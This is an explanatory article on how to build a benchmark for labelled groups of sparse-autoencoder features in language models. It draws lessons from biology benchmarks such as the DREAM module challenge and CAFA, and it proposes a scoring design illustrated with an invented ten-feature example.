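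Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with groups based on co-activation or decoder directions, so simpler methods may achieve part of the same success. They also adjusted their rules on pilot examples, although the other three domains were new to the method.

Some of the failures show that a label can describe a group's topic correctly without predicting the effect of amplifying it. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with the virtual-reality company Oculus, they amplified the company's group to get the name of its founder, Palmer Luckey, but the model favoured "Rift", the company's product. When they amplified the "Kansas" features to get Topeka, the state's capital, the model output "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas. "Cities in Kansas" would have been a better label for that group, but nobody would have learned this from seeing its features fire together.

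## How should a benchmark for feature groups and labels be built?

Birardi and Paulo chose their own questions, built their own groups and scored the results themselves. Most other tests of feature labels have worked the same way, so their scores can't be used to rank methods. Biologists had this problem with modules and gene functions, and now run shared benchmarks in which everyone works on the same data and someone else scores the results.

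### Modules scored on unseen evidence

Nobody has a list of the correct modules in a human cell, and GO is a risky substitute. Wright and colleagues point out that HumanNet, one of the networks that predicted GO terms best, was built using GO to choose its links. A benchmark based on GO would give HumanNet a higher score for having used GO.

Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, avoided this circularity by scoring modules on human genetics. They ran an open competition, the Disease Module Identification DREAM Challenge, with six networks of human genes or proteins, including a co-expression network built from 19,019 tissue samples. The organisers replaced the gene names with random numbers and used versions of the networks that were not public, so teams could not look up what was known about a gene. Teams could submit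 any number of non-overlapping modules of 3 to 100 genes. The final round had 42 methods that worked on one network at a time and 33 that combined several.

The scores came from 180 genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA variants that are more common in people with a certain disease or trait. A module counted as a success if its genes were more strongly associated with at least one trait than the other genes in the same network, at a false discovery rate of 5%. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome are often inherited together, so a single variant can make several of them look associated. The scoring software merged such genes before testing so that one finding wasn't counted several times. A benchmark for feature groups would similarly need to merge near-duplicate features before testing.

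Teams working on single networks could try their methods up to 25 times on 76 of the studies, and the final scores used the other 104. The organisers kept closely related traits, such as height in men and height in women, on the same side of this split so that no team could tune its method on one study and be tested on a near copy.

The best five single-network methods each found 55 to 60 successful modules across the six networks, and no other method found more than 50. The top five came from four families of algorithm. WGCNA was not competitive. Modularity, the quantity that Leiden maximises, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the score, so it is a poor replacement for a biological test. The number and average size of a method's modules didn't predict its score.

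The methods also found different modules. Within a network, only 46% of the successful modules closely matched a module found by another method. A benchmark that compared every submission with a single reference grouping would therefore have marked many useful modules as wrong.

To check whether small leads were reliable, Choobdar and colleagues rescored the methods on 1,000 random subsets of the final studies. They treated a method as tied with the leader if it scored at least as well in more than a quarter of the subsets. By this rule, combining networks gave no real advantage over the best single-network method, so the organisers declared no winner in that part of the contest.

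The score counts successes and doesn't penalize modules that match no trait. Submissions had between 16 and 1,552 modules per network, so a method could have found 60 successful modules along with hundreds of unsupported ones. An unsupported module isn't necessarily wrong, because the 180 studies cover only some traits. The network based on cancer cell lines produced few successes, which Choobdar and colleagues attribute to its having little to do with the traits they tested. The challenge didn't require teams to label their modules.

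### Settings tuned on other data

The DREAM organisers limited tuning by restricting the number of attempts. Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, measured how much tuning mattered. They ran 42 methods on nine expression data sets from *E. coli*, yeast, humans and simulations. They derived the known modules from records of which regulators control which genes, using three definitions of a module: genes that share at least one regulator, genes with exactly the same regulators, and genes densely linked in the regulatory network.

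Saelens and colleagues matched each module that a method found to the most similar known module and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two gene lists. The average of these similarities is the method's relevance. Its recovery is the same average taken over the known modules, each matched to the most similar module found. A method that finds one of ten separate modules perfectly, and nothing else, has a relevance of 1 and a recovery of 0.1, so both scores are needed. The researchers also added two scores based on pairs of genes. They divided each of the four scores by its average for 500 shuffled versions of the known modules, so that modules that are easy to match by chance would not dominate the results.

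They then found each method's best settings on one data set and used them to score the method on data from another organism. WGCNA was not very sensitive to the change. Ordinary hierarchical clustering and self-organising maps did much worse with these settings than with settings chosen on the data being scored. A paper that reports only results from the best settings will therefore overstate the performance of some methods more than others.

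The best methods overall split the expression table into independent components, so a gene can belong to several modules. Clustering did better with few samples. Saelens and colleagues recommend WGCNA as one of five clustering methods for getting an overview of a data set, although it did poorly in the DREAM challenge. The two benchmarks used different data and different definitions of success, so neither ranking is sure to hold for another task.

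On human data, the methods generally did no better than chance. Saelens and colleagues attribute this to false entries in the record of human regulators, and they used a different score for those data sets. They may well be right, but a benchmark can't detect a real failure if its organisers change the score whenever every method fails.

The records are also incomplete: slightly more than half the genes belonged to no known module. Saelens and colleagues removed these genes from the modules before scoring, because counting them as errors would have penalised methods for grouping genes that nobody had studied. This is a fair way to score the methods, but it leaves the most useful predictions untested. If a module has 10 genes with known regulators and 40 without, its score depends only on the 10, while a biologist who relies on guilt by association mostly wants to know about the 40.

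### Predictions made before the answers are known

A method may already have seen a benchmark's hidden labels elsewhere. To avoid this, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) tests predictions against labels that don't exist when the predictions are made. The organisers publish a large set of protein sequences, and teams predict GO terms for them by a deadline. The organisers then wait several months and use the proteins that gain experimental annotations in that time as the test set.

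The first round, in 2010–2011, had about 47,000 proteins, of which around 750 gained suitable annotations within six months. The fifth, in 2023, had 141,865 sequences, and *ProtBoost* (2024) explains that teams did not know which of them would be scored. According to *Whole-proteome structure/function prediction in uropathogenic E. coli*, 1,625 teams from 96 countries entered that round. *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation* (Friedberg, 2025) announced the latest round in October 2025, with $50,000 in prizes.

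A benchmark needs a well-designed score as well as a clean test set. In *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) rescored 16 entries from the first round and two standard tools, and compared them with a predictor that gave every protein the same list of GO terms, ordered by how common each term is. On the score the organisers first proposed, only three of the 18 methods beat this list for biological processes, and only six for molecular functions. Predicting only "molecular function", which is true of every protein in that test, still scored 0.19, compared with an average of 0.45 for the 18 methods. The problem disappeared when Gillis and Pavlidis ranked the proteins for each function instead. The fixed list then had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the methods averaged 0.63 for biological processes.

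Some correct predictions also did not anticipate new evidence. Gillis and Pavlidis looked up the ten most informative ones and found that the evidence for all ten had been available before the deadline, in some cases for decades, but curators had not yet entered it.

Later rounds have dealt with part of this problem. For the third round, *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* describes a batch of apparently new annotations for the fungus *Candida albicans* that had long been public in another database. The organisers deleted those dated before the deadline. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) also examines performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations. It reports better accuracy in the fifth round than in any earlier one.

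For the third round, biologists also ran new experiments to get answers that entrants could not have seen. They tested mutants of *C. albicans* and of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to find the genes that each needs to form biofilms, which are layers of cells stuck to a surface. The fungus needed 245 of the genes tested, and only five of these were already annotated with biofilm formation. No entry had an AUROC above 0.60 in either species. In the bacterium, simple rules based on correlated gene expression beat every entry, so co-expression can still add information that methods based mainly on protein sequences miss.

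The experiment also failed to detect 29 fungal genes that did have the annotation. Some are needed only under conditions the biologists had not used. Similarly, a feature group may affect a model's output only on certain prompts, so a single failed intervention is weak evidence that the group's label is wrong.

Missing annotations are CAFA's main remaining weakness, and *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that counting predictions as errors when the annotation is missing biases the scores. Suppose one method is right 60% of the time about obscure proteins, for which curators have recorded only 10% of the true functions. Another is right 30% of the time about well-known proteins, for which they have recorded half. Scored this way, the first method appears to be right 6% of the time and the second 15%, so the less accurate method scores higher.

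Waiting longer reduces this error. The fourth round had 148 methods and five years of new annotations. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of methods in the traditional tests stayed stable over those years, so missing annotations may distort the methods' scores more than their order. The ranking was less stable for proteins that already had some annotations of the same kind, and the methods did worse on these proteins.

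*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the competition into a continuous test. Teams submit a packaged program instead of a list of predictions. The organisers run it offline, so it cannot look up newer data, and rescore its predictions whenever a new batch of annotations appears, about every eight weeks. They also score four baselines, including one that predicts each GO term in proportion to how common it is.

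### What exists for features

For neural networks, the closest equivalent of a known set of regulators is a model whose internal workings were specified in advance. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Because the program is known, we also know what each part of the network does. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains small transformers trained to carry out a known algorithm through chosen components. Their weights are more like those of an ordinary model than the weights Tracr produces.

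Researchers mainly use models with planted circuits to check whether a method finds the right components, but these models could test groups and labels too. A method should group the features for one variable of the planted program, and the label should describe that variable. Success might not carry over to real language models, though. Saelens and colleagues found that the best settings for simulated data were usually very different from those for real data, and they never used one kind of data to tune methods for the other. Planted models are probably most useful for catching methods that fail even when the answer is simple.

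SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), scores whole SAEs on eight measures. One is how well labels written by a language model predict when single features fire. Others measure absorption and whether removing a few features erases one concept while leaving others intact. The removal tests intervene on sets of features, but the benchmark's procedure selects each set for a concept that already has a name, and participants don't submit groups or group labels.

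The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has two parts. The first tests whether a method can find the components and links that a model uses for a task such as arithmetic. The second tests whether it can find where a model represents a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Changing that part of the model should alter the output as a change in the variable would. SAE features did no better than neurons in the second part. MIB's causal tests are strict, but the organisers supply the task or variable, so a method doesn't have to discover a group and label it.

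Birardi and Paulo's swap test is closer to a benchmark of labelled groups. They released their code and the data from 44,596 interventions, and other researchers can apply the test to any grouping method. However, it covers only questions that link one named thing to another, such as a city to its state and capital. Some of these questions are also poor tests. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska rarely worked, probably because the model seldom ranks those states' capitals first even without an intervention. Patel, Zhang and Hu's text detection test also scores group labels, but its wrong options are often easy to reject.

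### A design for labelled groups

A benchmark for feature groups doesn't need CAFA's long wait, because the organisers can run new text through the model whenever they like. They can also record exactly which features fire on it, so no entries are missing. They still have no list of correct labels, so the benchmark has to score each label by what it predicts. It could work as follows:

1. The organisers train new SAEs on at least two language models, number the features at random, and release their activations on one collection of documents.
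2. Each team submits two programs by a deadline. One sorts the features into groups, and the other writes a label for any group it receives, including what should happen if someone amplifies or suppresses the group.
3. After the deadline, the organisers collect new documents. They test whether each label predicts which passages activate the group's members, using near misses as well as random passages.
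4. Someone who has seen only the labels writes prompts for interventions and specifies which answers should change and which should not. The organisers fix the strength of the interventions beforehand on practice groups.
5. The labelling program also receives random groups of the same size, whose members fire as often as those of the real groups, and contaminated groups. It isn't told which are which.
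6. The organisers publish the results for every group and member, the mean, the share of groups that beat the random ones, and the share of the model's activity that the groups cover.
7. Teams get a limited number of attempts on a practice set. The final scores come from hidden documents and prompts, and from a language model that was not in the practice set.

Step 1 needs new SAEs because labels for many public ones are online, so the teams may have read them and their language models may have been trained on them. Some features reappear when someone retrains an SAE, so a team could still match them to public features and copy those labels. Running the programs offline, as Phan and colleagues do, would make this harder.

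If grouping and labelling are done by separate programs, the organisers can run one team's labelling program on another team's groups. If every labelling program does badly on the same groups, the problem is probably in the groups. The labelling program also has to be able to answer "no common theme", which would score 0.5 in the detection test, the same as guessing.

The tests should also use different evidence from that used to form the groups. Interventions are a fairly independent test of groups based on co-activation. For groups based on estimated effects, like those of Arora and colleagues, held-out text is the harder test, and interventions must at least use new prompts.

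The organisers should publish more than the mean detection score, because the mean hides how much a team's groups vary. If half of the groups score 0.95 and the other half 0.55, the mean is the same as if they all scored 0.75. A researcher would probably prefer the first set, provided that the report identifies the good half. Publishing the share of groups that pass would also discourage teams from submitting hundreds of weak groups in the hope that some pass. A few weak groups will pass by luck, so the organisers need to correct for the number of groups, as the organisers of the DREAM challenge did.

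### An imagined group of ten features

In an invented example, a team submits a group of ten features with the label "oven temperatures in recipes". The organisers collect ten new passages that activate each feature, and a judge decides whether the label fits each passage. For seven of the features, the label fits about 86% of the passages on average. For the other three, it fits only 15%. The mean across all ten features is about 65%, which is not close to either figure.

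The organisers also collect passages that activate none of the ten features. Some are random, and others are near misses, such as weather reports, which mention temperatures but not ovens. The judge correctly rejects 99% of the random passages, so the detection score is (0.65 + 0.99)/2 = 0.82. It rejects 91% of the near misses, so the score with those is (0.65 + 0.91)/2 = 0.78.

For the interventions, they amplify the group on 100 prompts that ask for something other than a temperature, such as a baking time, and count how often the model gives an oven temperature instead. They then suppress the group on 100 other recipe prompts that don't involve temperatures and count how many correct answers the model loses. The last column gives the score that only 5% of random groups exceed.

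| | The group | Contaminated version | Top 5% of random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with random passages | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Detection with near misses | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Oven temperatures after amplifying | 41 | 12 | 2 |
| Other recipe answers lost after suppressing | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The group does well in the first three rows, so the label would have passed a benchmark with only those tests. In the last row, a high number is bad, because the label gives no reason to expect that suppressing the group would affect baking times or quantities. The results for single members suggest that this effect comes from the three features that don't match the label. Those features fire on recipes in general, so suppressing them also damages other answers about recipes.

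The team could change the label to "recipes, especially oven temperatures", or drop the three features. Suppose it drops them, and the number of lost answers on the same 100 prompts falls from 30 to 6. That result is too favourable, because the team chose which features to drop after seeing the group's results on those prompts. The organisers therefore test the seven remaining features on 100 new prompts, where suppressing them loses nine answers. This is one more than the cut-off for random groups of seven, so the smaller group still narrowly fails.
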